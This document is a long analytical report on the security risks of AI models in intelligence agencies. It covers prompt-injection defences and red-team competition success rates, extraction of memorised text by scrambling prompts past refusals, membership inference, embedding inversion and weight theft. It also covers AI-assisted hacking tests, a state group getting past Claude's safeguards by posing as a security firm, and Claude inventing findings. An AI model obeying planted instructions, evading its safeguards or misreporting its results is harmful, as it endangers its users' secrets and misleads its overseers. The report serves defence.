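An input filter checks text before the model reads it and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Simple filters look for suspicious phrases, and more advanced ones use another model to judge the text. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The EchoLeak attack got past a more advanced filter because it was worded like ordinary office email.

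Filters may be even harder to use in intelligence work. Intercepted messages contain many real instructions, such as orders to move a ship or delete a file. A filter strict enough to stop attacks could also remove the message an analyst most needs. Flagging suspicious passages instead of removing them would avoid that loss, but someone would have to read them all.

Published test results can also make a filter look better than it is. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which attackers easily got past defences that had been reported to block every attack, by adapting to them. An intelligence service that has studied a filter may therefore get past it, even if the filter stops older attacks.

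### Training models to ignore embedded instructions

Developers also train models on examples of planted instructions and reward them for carrying on with the user's task. This has helped a lot, although success rates vary widely from test to test.

The security company Gray Swan ran a large public competition with AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes to test how easily models can be hijacked. In late 2025, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models across 41 scenarios. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and also hid it from the user. In most of the others, the model only had to take the action. The competitors succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 percent of attempts. They hijacked every model at least once, and some attack methods worked on several companies' models and in about half the scenarios.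 More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

These rates don't predict how often attacks would work in practice. Competitors could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit for attacks that get only one exchange with the model. But the competitors were members of the public competing for a shared $40,000 prize pool, and a foreign intelligence service could spend much more.

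VentureBeat reports how the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, changed with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures for two later models. The table lists these results alongside the competition's best and worst.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
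| Gemini 2.5 Pro, public competition | Rate per attempt | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, public competition | Rate per attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, writing code | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same, after more attempts | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |
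| Claude Opus 5, using a web browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

How well Opus 4.6 resisted attacks depended heavily on the setting, so a good result for a coding agent is weak evidence that an assistant that reads screens is safe. Repeated attempts raised the attacker's success rate from 17.8 percent on one try to 78.6 percent within 200. If every try had an independent 17.8 percent chance, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200. The lower actual rate suggests that every attack failed on some test tasks, while others were easy to attack.

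The zero for Opus 5 is impressive but doesn't prove that the model is immune. If 1 percent of all browser tasks were vulnerable, there would still be more than a one-in-four chance that a random set of 129 contained none of them. Models have continued to improve. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark.

Other models do worse. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that an average of 19.6 percent of attacks succeeded when a language model judged the results, or 15.4 percent by a simpler automatic check. The models tested included older and smaller ones, such as GPT-4o-mini. The attacks also made models worse at ordinary tasks. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 77.5 to 62.6 percent, so a planted passage could worsen the answer an analyst gets even if the model didn't do what the attacker wanted.

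If an agency uses an open-weight model, an adversary can also download the original model and, as with image models, test attacks on it until one works. The adversary then plants only the text that worked. The agency's own fine-tuning and search program may stop the attack from working, but the agency would never see the earlier failed attempts that might have given a warning.

Gray Swan has kept rerunning its competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The reruns are useful because a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date.

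### Separating trusted from untrusted text

A developer can label outside text to help the model treat it as information. Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping it in tags and telling the model never to obey anything between them. David C cites Microsoft research which found that marking text this way makes injection harder. But the tags are just more tokens, and the model may still ignore them.

Keeping untrusted text away from secrets and tools gives much stronger protection. David C repeats a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level. A stranger who posts an article online isn't allowed to read the agency's reports or send messages on its network, so under this rule an assistant that has read the article shouldn't be able to either.

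The analyst's assistant breaks this rule because its model receives both classified and public passages and can send messages. The agency could split the work between two models. The first, without access to secrets or tools, would read public articles and fill in a short form with fields such as the date, ship and location. Ordinary software would check the form and pass it to the second model, which can read classified reports. The form would leave little room for a planted instruction to reach the second model, but the analyst would lose any detail that didn't fit the form.

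David C describes a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the university ETH Zurich, as one of the first major attempts to stop prompt injection by design. It also uses two models. One receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program, such as "search for reports, summarize them, send the summary to this colleague". The other reads the untrusted documents but can't use tools. Conventional software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks steps that break its rules. A planted passage can't add a step, because the model that writes the program never receives it.

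This design completed 77 percent of a standard set of agent tasks, slightly fewer than the 84 percent completed by an unprotected system. It also can't guarantee an accurate answer. The model that reads the documents may still follow instructions in a planted passage and write a misleading summary, which the software would then deliver to the right colleague. Analysts would still need links to the original passages and time to check them.

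### Limiting tools and permissions

A hijacked assistant can do only as much damage as its tools' permissions allow. Anthropic says that any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed to prompt injection. David C advises developers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker can use the assistant's tools directly.

Conventional software should enforce the limits, because the wording of a document can't change the software's rules. For example, the message tool could check which documents the assistant has read during the conversation and send messages only to people cleared for all of them. This would sometimes block harmless messages, but it would also stop a hijacked assistant from passing secrets to an uncleared colleague. An assistant that only answers questions could go without the message tool.

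FDD argues that most agent failures happen because someone gave the agent authority it should never have had. It recommends that an agency first identify the outcomes it can't accept, then design the system so that they can't happen. This works well for leaks and unauthorized actions, which software can block, but less well for corrupted analysis, because no simple rule can recognize a summary that leaves out the most important fact.

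### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve risky actions can stop an attack, but only if that person sees what the assistant is about to do. If a hijacked assistant describes a message as a routine update, an analyst who reads only the description will approve it. Software outside the model should generate the approval screen, which should show the message's recipient and full text.

People can't check everything an agent does, either. Agents usually log the tools they use, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these logs are too long and complicated for most users to inspect. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may also stop reading them carefully, so approval is more likely to work if the agency saves it for a few serious actions. Approval wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left when the user's software loaded an image, and nobody would normally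 think that needs approval.

### Can developers solve the problem?

The Decoder's headline suggests that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in web browsers, while David C doubts that anyone will ever solve it completely. The test results are compatible with David C's argument, because training can make attacks rare without creating a firm boundary between instructions and data. David C advises reducing both the likelihood of an attack and the harm it can do.

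The acceptable success rate for these attacks depends on the assistant's job. A 2 percent rate might be acceptable for an assistant that summarizes public news for a person who checks the sources, but it would be much too high for one that can send secret files without approval, since a determined government can plant many documents. David C advises against using language models where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

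This is a good reason for agencies to prefer designs that limit the damage, even as models improve. Such designs still protect secrets if an adversary finds an attack that no test included. They don't prevent corrupted analysis, however. Better training remains valuable because it is one of the few protections against that.

### What the NSA and its allies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) is joint advice on AI agents, published on April 30, 2026, by the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers prompt injection and other dangers, such as agents that pursue a goal in ways nobody intended.

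Its main recommendation is that organizations use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material, and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Organizations should also introduce agents gradually, give them little access at first, and be able to undo what they have done.

Much of the guidance's detailed advice concerns permissions. Each agent should have its own identity and only the access its task requires, and the system should check that access at every request, not just at the start. In one example, a purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

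The agencies describe input filters as only a partial defence and recommend several layers of protection, with separate agents for different jobs. A person should approve actions that are hard to reverse or could do serious damage, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Agents also shouldn't be able to alter the logs of their actions.

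The guidance warns that gaps in current testing methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. It advises organizations, until those methods improve, to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritize containing the risk over gains in efficiency.

Taken literally, this advice would rule out the analyst's assistant, which handles classified reports and can send messages, and many of the AI agents that intelligence agencies say they want. The document is written for governments and industry, and agencies may have separate classified rules for their own systems. But the NSA endorsed it less than two months before the president told the military and the intelligence community to adopt advanced AI faster. An agency that wants to follow both the advice and the president's instruction could begin with an assistant that only reads and answers, keep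 public and classified material in separate models, and add the message tool only once software outside the model controls who can receive what.

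## What can a model reveal about the classified data it has handled?

An AI assistant can reveal secrets even when no one has planted instructions to make it do so. Training leaves traces of documents in a model's weights, and a search system stores a numerical version of every passage it can find. Researchers have recovered text from both in experiments on public data. The safest arrangement for most classified material is to keep it out of the weights and let the assistant retrieve only what its user is allowed to read. Even then, several permitted documents can together reveal a secret that none of them reveals alone.

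### Text that a model has memorized

A model has memorized a passage if its weights hold enough information about the passage to make the model unusually likely to write it. Extraction means prompting the model until it writes the passage. Earlier research cited in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that extraction becomes easier as models get larger and as a passage appears more often in the training data. Repetition may make intelligence reports vulnerable, since the same background paragraph about a class of ship can appear in dozens of them.

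In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, told it to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more. Counting only long stretches that matched the book almost word for word, they recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1.

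Gemini and Grok complied at once. The other two complied only after the researchers tried scrambling the request's spelling and word order, which took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. Training a model to refuse is therefore weak protection for a secret it has memorized. But most of the team's experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less. A famous novel is probably copied and quoted many times on the web, so a report that appears once in the training data should be much harder to extract.

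A model can reproduce a passage from its training data without having memorized it, because a good model can guess how a sentence ends. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage from its training data, the model wrote the next 10 tokens correctly 7.5 percent of the time, compared with about 1.8 percent for similar passages it had never trained on. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore guesses.

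Wrongly concluding that a model hasn't memorized a report is more dangerous for an agency than wrongly concluding that it has. In tests on books with Llama 3.1 70B, a passage could count as memorized even if the model's chance of writing it was as low as 1 in 10²⁷. At a billion attempts per second, producing such a passage would take about 30 billion years. An agency therefore can't show that a model holds no trace of a report just by questioning it. Someone who has the weights can calculate the probability of the model writing a sentence they already suspect, without waiting for the model to produce it.

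### Telling whether a document was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker must already have the record, but in intelligence work, the fact that an agency also has it can be secret. If a foreign ministry could tell that a US model had trained on one of the ministry's cables, it would know that someone had intercepted or leaked the cable.

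Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, compare a fine-tuned model with the original it came from. Both models read the same text, and the attacker records each one's loss at every token, which measures how much the token surprised the model. Comparing the averages works poorly, because fine-tuning on naval reports makes all naval writing less surprising, whether or not the model trained on it. The researchers instead slide a short window along the text and let each position vote:

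score = share of windows in which the original model's loss is higher than the fine-tuned model's

They average this score over several window lengths. A high score suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning data.

Across eleven datasets, the method had an average ROC-AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier attack. When set to wrongly flag 1 percent of other texts, it found 14.6 percent of the training texts, up from 5.2 percent. Suppose the ministry tests 1,000 cables and the model trained on 100 of them. The attack would correctly flag about 15 and wrongly flag about 9. The ministry's investigators could start with those 24 cables, though a flag wouldn't prove that any particular cable had leaked.

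The attack requires the loss at each token from both the original model and the fine-tuned one. The shipyard assistant's original model is public, but the fine-tuned version is on a classified network, so only an insider or a thief could run the attack.

Text from the first, much larger stage of training is harder to identify, probably because that stage uses an enormous amount of text and repeats little of it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to a billion weights, and the attack's ROC-AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Fine-tuning on an agency's own reports is riskier because it uses a small collection, often several times over.

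### Recovering text from a search index

A system can store secrets in an unfamiliar form even if its model never trains on them. The assistant's search program keeps a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each passage. People can't read these numbers, so an engineer might treat the index of embeddings as less sensitive than the documents.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, show why that would be a mistake. They trained a program to guess a text from its embedding. A second program embeds the guess, compares the result with the original embedding and revises the guess, up to five times. Training both programs for one of OpenAI's embedding models took about 61 hours on five graphics processors, which any intelligence service could afford.

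The attack recovered 47.4 percent of health-related prompts, 24.5 percent of general prompts and 14.4 percent of Wikipedia passages exactly, ignoring capital letters and spacing. Each text was 60 to 80 characters long, roughly one short sentence. Passages in a real document store are usually longer and presumably harder to recover exactly. The health prompts may have been easier to recover because many used similar wording. The study did not measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, which an adversary might want most.

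Every attack for reconstructing text from embeddings compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) requires either access to the embedding model or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings. An agency that uses a publicly available embedding model gives an adversary access to that model.

Adding random noise to embeddings can make recovery harder, but it presumably also makes searches less accurate. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes another proposed defence, multiplying every embedding by a secret number *k*, and explains why it fails. An attacker can divide each list *v* by its own length, which cancels the secret:

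*kv* / |*kv*| = *v* / |*v*|

Elaasar and Lopes recommend protecting embeddings as carefully as the text they came from. An agency following this advice would treat an index of embeddings made from top secret reports, and any backup of it, as top secret.

### Need-to-know and combined secrets

A top secret clearance doesn't entitle its holder to read every top secret document. Agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, each of which requires separate approval, and a person must also need the information for their work. Markings on each document and permissions on each file enforce these rules.

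Training separates facts from their classification markings. Suppose the agency fine-tunes the shipyard assistant on two compartments, one containing satellite analysis and the other containing reports from a human source inside the yard. An analyst cleared only for the satellite material asks why a submarine's launch is late. The model answers that inspectors found faulty welds, which only the human source had reported. The analyst now knows a detail that could help identify the source. Nobody opened a restricted file, so the access logs would show nothing unusual.

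Documents the user is allowed to read can also reveal secrets when combined. A purchase of welding equipment, an officer's transfer and a change in harbour traffic may each be harmless, but together they might reveal a launch date. Under long-standing US classification rules, a collection can be considered more sensitive than its parts. An assistant makes such combinations much easier to find. A set of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, far more than an analyst could compare.

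The Pentagon may eventually use AI to help with this problem. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports an October pilot meant to replace outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying material. A tool that looked for dangerous combinations of information across compartments would have to read every compartment, so it would need tighter protection than almost any other system on the network.

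### Three ways to limit leaks

Agencies can train a separate model for each compartment, check the user's clearance when the system retrieves documents, or use a training method called differential privacy.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model for each compartment | Answers based on a compartment the user can't access | Secrets combined from material within one compartment |
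| Retrieval that checks clearance | The same, if the documents have correct markings and the model hasn't trained on them | Secrets combined from documents the user may read |
| Differential privacy | Recovering or identifying one training record | Facts that appear in many records |

Separate models for each compartment are the simplest to understand, but they are expensive and each learns from less material. They also can't easily answer questions that span compartments. An agency could train a model for each combination of clearances, but ten compartments have 1,023 possible combinations.

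With clearance-checking retrieval, the search program removes documents the user can't access before it gives anything to the model. The agency can withdraw a document or change someone's access immediately, whereas reliably removing a report from a model's weights means retraining the model without it. The same check has to cover saved conversations and stored answers, or one user's secrets may reach another through them. The drawback is that the model doesn't learn the agency's jargon or habits of analysis from its most sensitive reports.

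Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ by one record, *M* the training process and *S* any set of models that it might produce. Training is differentially private if, for every such *D*, *D′* and *S*:

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases that break the limit. If ε is 0.1, including a record can make a given result at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from δ. If ε is 2, the factor is about 7.4. Developers usually provide the guarantee by limiting how much each record can change the weights at every training step and adding random noise.

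The noise makes models worse. Google used this method in 2025 to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, and found that it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

The guarantee also fits intelligence poorly because it weakens with every extra record that contains the same fact. With ten such records, the factor becomes e^(10ε), which is about 485 million when ε is 2 and leaves almost no guarantee. A source's codename might appear in 50 reports. Differential privacy may be useful for protecting individual people's records, but it can't enforce need-to-know, because agencies want the model to learn the facts that recur.

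The best default for the analyst's assistant is a retrieval system that checks each user's clearance. The agency could still fine-tune the model on past reports that all the assistant's users are allowed to read.

### Training commercial models on classified data

In March 2026, news reports described a Pentagon plan to let AI companies train models on classified data. Commercial models could already read such data but not learn from it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Training would take place in accredited data centers on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would need security clearances to see it. The department planned to test the approach on unclassified data first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the training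 would produce separate versions of the models for military use.

beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes a warning from MIT Technology Review, which broke the story, that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models. Separate military versions should keep those secrets from the public, but they don't stop the secrets from passing between compartments inside the government. Owning the data also doesn't settle who may keep or copy the model weights.

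It is unclear whether this training has begun. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They include a contract covering OpenAI's deployment on classified networks, but many of the documents are heavily redacted. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic to other companies by September. Running a model on a classified network doesn't require training it on classified data. The move away from Anthropic shows a practical reason to avoid such training, since an agency that drops a supplier would otherwise have to account for every copy of a model trained on secrets.

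Section 408 of the House's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have given the president 180 days to issue or update rules for the whole intelligence community on training AI models with classified information. The rules were to make as much data available for training as the law and the need to protect the data allowed, including data at the most sensitive levels.

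The House intelligence committee approved the bill, but the proposal did not become law. The enacted *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) has four sections on AI in the intelligence community, and none matches the proposal. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* gives no reason for the omission, but it urges agencies to evaluate the training data and weights of AI systems they are considering. The committees also wrote a classified annex, which could address the subject. Without a common public rule, an outsider can't tell whether two agencies would treat the same report the same way.

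### Stealing the weights

A model trained on classified data is itself secret, because an adversary with a stolen copy could try to extract memorized text, run membership tests and check guesses about the data, with no query limits or logging. If the agency started from an open-weight model, the adversary could also compare the stolen weights with the public original to see what the agency's training had changed, and the stolen copy would be better than the original for practising evasion attacks and prompt injections.

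A model file is small enough to steal. One with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. The most likely thieves are an employee or contractor with access to the servers, or a foreign intelligence service that recruits one. Hackers would find it harder to get the file off an isolated network, but they might reach a copy at the company or data center that trained the model. Limiting how fast data can leave a server gives defenders more time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, copying 140 gigabytes takes about 39 hours.

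An adversary can also imitate a model without taking its file, by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The copy learns only from the answers, so it would miss any memorized data that doesn't appear in them. The attack also requires continuing access and leaves a record of queries. On a classified network, an insider would have to send that many questions and then smuggle out the answers, so taking the file would be easier. An agency that makes a smaller model this way for its own use should still classify it, since the answers may contain secrets.

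### How well developers protect weights

RAND proposed five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organizations |
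| SL5 | Those organizations' highest-priority operations |

A model trained on classified data needs SL4 or SL5, because foreign intelligence services would have the strongest reason to steal it. RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the government's security agencies. Under the House bill, the NSA would also identify which security levels, if any, would need substantial government involvement, as part of a plan to defend advanced AI from theft.

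Developers are hard to place on this scale in 2026 because they publish goals and summaries instead of detailed evidence. Anthropic's stronger safeguards, adopted in May 2025, were meant to stop criminals and most other thieves, but not states that specifically targeted the company. No developer appears to have shown publicly that it meets SL4 or SL5.

A developer's security level also covers only the computers it controls. An agency that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on a classified network has to protect the resulting weights itself. If a company does the training, its accredited data center needs to be as secure as the network where the model will run, because a thief can steal whichever copy is easier to reach.

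## How does AI-assisted hacking change the risk to the agencies' ordinary networks?

Even an intelligence agency that uses no AI runs web servers, email and login systems, and AI has made flaws in such software cheaper to find and exploit. In November 2026, British government testers had an OpenAI model attack a hardened simulated network, and it succeeded in every run at a median cost of $168. Real attackers have so far mostly used AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster. Agencies also have to install security fixes so quickly that doing so can break their networks. Officials gave this as the reason for an outage at the NSA that November.

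### How AI speeds up an intrusion

An intruder has to learn what software a target runs, find a flaw in it (a vulnerability) and write code that takes advantage of it (an exploit). Once inside, the intruder collects passwords, moves between computers and looks for information worth stealing. Skilled people used to do most of this by hand, so even a large intelligence service had to save them for its most valuable targets.

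AI has improved quickly at finding flaws. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, its GPT-6 Astra model worked on 20 serious vulnerabilities and also found and used two zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't know about (Fortune, 2026). *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests of the same model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 percent at each of those levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

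AI also speeds up the later steps of an attack. A model can try one route through a network after another and change its plan when something fails. It can also sort stolen documents, much as the NSA wants AI to triage intercepted messages.

Many intruders get in without finding a new flaw. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, as Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

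None of these steps requires the target to use AI. Cheaper attacks also make more systems worth attacking. A personnel database or a small contractor's file server may not have been worth weeks of an expert's time, but it could easily be worth spending $168 to attack.

### The UK's simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that both models solved a simulation of the office network of an invented company that does sensitive research. The institute built the simulation with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier simulations, it had no weak route built in for models to find, so they had to discover their own.

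The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in the headline was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which shows that it was reliable on this network, but the sample is small. A model that succeeded 80 percent of the time would still succeed 12 times in a row about 7 percent of the time.

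Progress has been fast. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. It also reported that both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its simulations before.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

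- The network had automatic security controls, but no defenders were watching it or responding.
- The testers had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse to help with hacking.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers intended, although they had no passwords.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

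The setup error weakens the result as evidence about breaking in from outside. The error matters less to an intelligence agency worried about insiders, because a recruited employee or an infected laptop would give a foreign service a similar starting point. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

The lack of defenders is a bigger gap. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports a study by the security company and the University of Naples in which an automated defender that changed the network during the attack cut AI attackers' success to between 0 and 55 percent. The company sells this kind of defence, and the study doesn't show how well the defence would work against Astra. But the finding is a good reason not to treat 12 out of 12 as a forecast for a network with a security team.

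Safeguards would stop many people from misusing AI models for hacking, but perhaps not a patient attacker. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to risky ones, so a real attacker might lose access before succeeding. No company can monitor or restrict the use of an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computers.

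### A state-linked campaign in 2025

The best-known case of a government-linked group using AI this way became public a year earlier. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for using its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation by itself, according to the law firm Paul Weiss's summary of Anthropic's figures. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

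Outside researchers criticized Anthropic for not publishing any of the technical traces that defenders normally share after an attack, such as the addresses the hackers used. Without them, nobody else could look for the same group or check Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, a security specialist, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others pointed out that the group had relied on common hacking tools. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated and sometimes invented findings, such as passwords that didn't work.

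The 80 to 90 percent figure also measures how much of the work Claude did, not how important it was. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps. Because Anthropic could see the group's requests, the case is fairly good evidence that a state-linked group tried to automate ordinary intrusions with a commercial model. It is weaker evidence that the model could have run the campaign alone. The criticism of Claude's abilities in 2025 is of little use in judging the 2026 models, which took over Zero Energy without human help.

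### The Five Eyes warning and what followed

On June 22, 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. The NSA was among the agencies that published it. They urged organizations to act quickly because AI was transforming both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." According to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the agencies had already seen AI make intrusions more efficient, and they told senior leaders to treat the risk as their own responsibility instead of leaving it to technical staff.

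At first, the evidence for the warning was mostly about software flaws. By late September software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. The situation was much the same in early November, when NCSC chief Richard Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, as Martin reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

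Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) adds that the attackers used no new weaknesses. They combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with software written for legitimate security testing. The most prominent of these programs was Artex, which some officials suspect was used in the November breach of the CIA, NGA and ODNI open-source system.

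The warning about timing therefore looks right, at least for the number of attacks. The strongest abilities seen in tests, such as finding new flaws and building tools to exploit them, do not yet appear common in real attacks. That may be because most criminals don't need them. A foreign intelligence service that used them would also try hard to avoid discovery.

### More flaws than agencies can patch

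Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had entered the public record that year by mid-November, or about 310 a day. This was over twice the total for all of 2025, and Clubic reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Horne said that the project that maintains Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October alone.

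Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded vulnerabilities. That share has barely changed, but the total has doubled, so the number of exploited vulnerabilities has also roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. This doesn't necessarily contradict the British officials who had seen no matching rise in attacks, because attackers can use one vulnerability thousands of times or only once.

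An agency can't wait to see which flaws attackers choose. Suppose 2,000 of the year's vulnerabilities affect software the agency runs. If they are typical, attackers will exploit about 28 of them somewhere. If 1 patch in 200 breaks something, installing all 2,000 patches would cause about 10 breakdowns. The agency can reduce both risks by patching the most exposed and most dangerous flaws first, but it will sometimes guess wrong.

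AI also gives agencies less time to decide how to respond to a newly announced flaw. The NCSC warned in 2025 that the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks on it had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours. Patching that fast leaves little time to check that a patch works.

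### The NSA outage of November 2026

On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs on many of the world's web servers, released a patch for a group of flaws called PHP2Shell. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a server without a password or any earlier access. The NSA announced the same day that the risk required agencies across the US government to patch immediately. It advised organizations that couldn't update a system at once to take it offline.

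Four weeks later, on Tuesday, November 17, NSANet, the internal network that NSA employees use to send each other classified information, began to fail. The agency staggered arrivals at its headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, and by evening had closed the site to most staff. The network was working again on Wednesday, but the agency still limited how many people came in because logging in put the most strain on it, according to a person familiar with the situation in Matishak's *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026). The disruption lasted three days and also affected the agency's site in Georgia. By Friday most work was back to normal.

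The NSA described the cause as "scheduled routine maintenance" and said its most important systems had kept working. Unnamed sources agreed that intelligence operations had continued, including the Georgia site's work on the Middle East, but outsiders can't check this.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was more specific in a television interview quoted in Matishak's *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (2026). He said the government had been patching systems because of the PHP flaws, and some had "not come back up when you patch them as expected". The two explanations are compatible, since an agency can schedule a patch as maintenance, but "routine" understates the urgency of the NSA's own advice in October.

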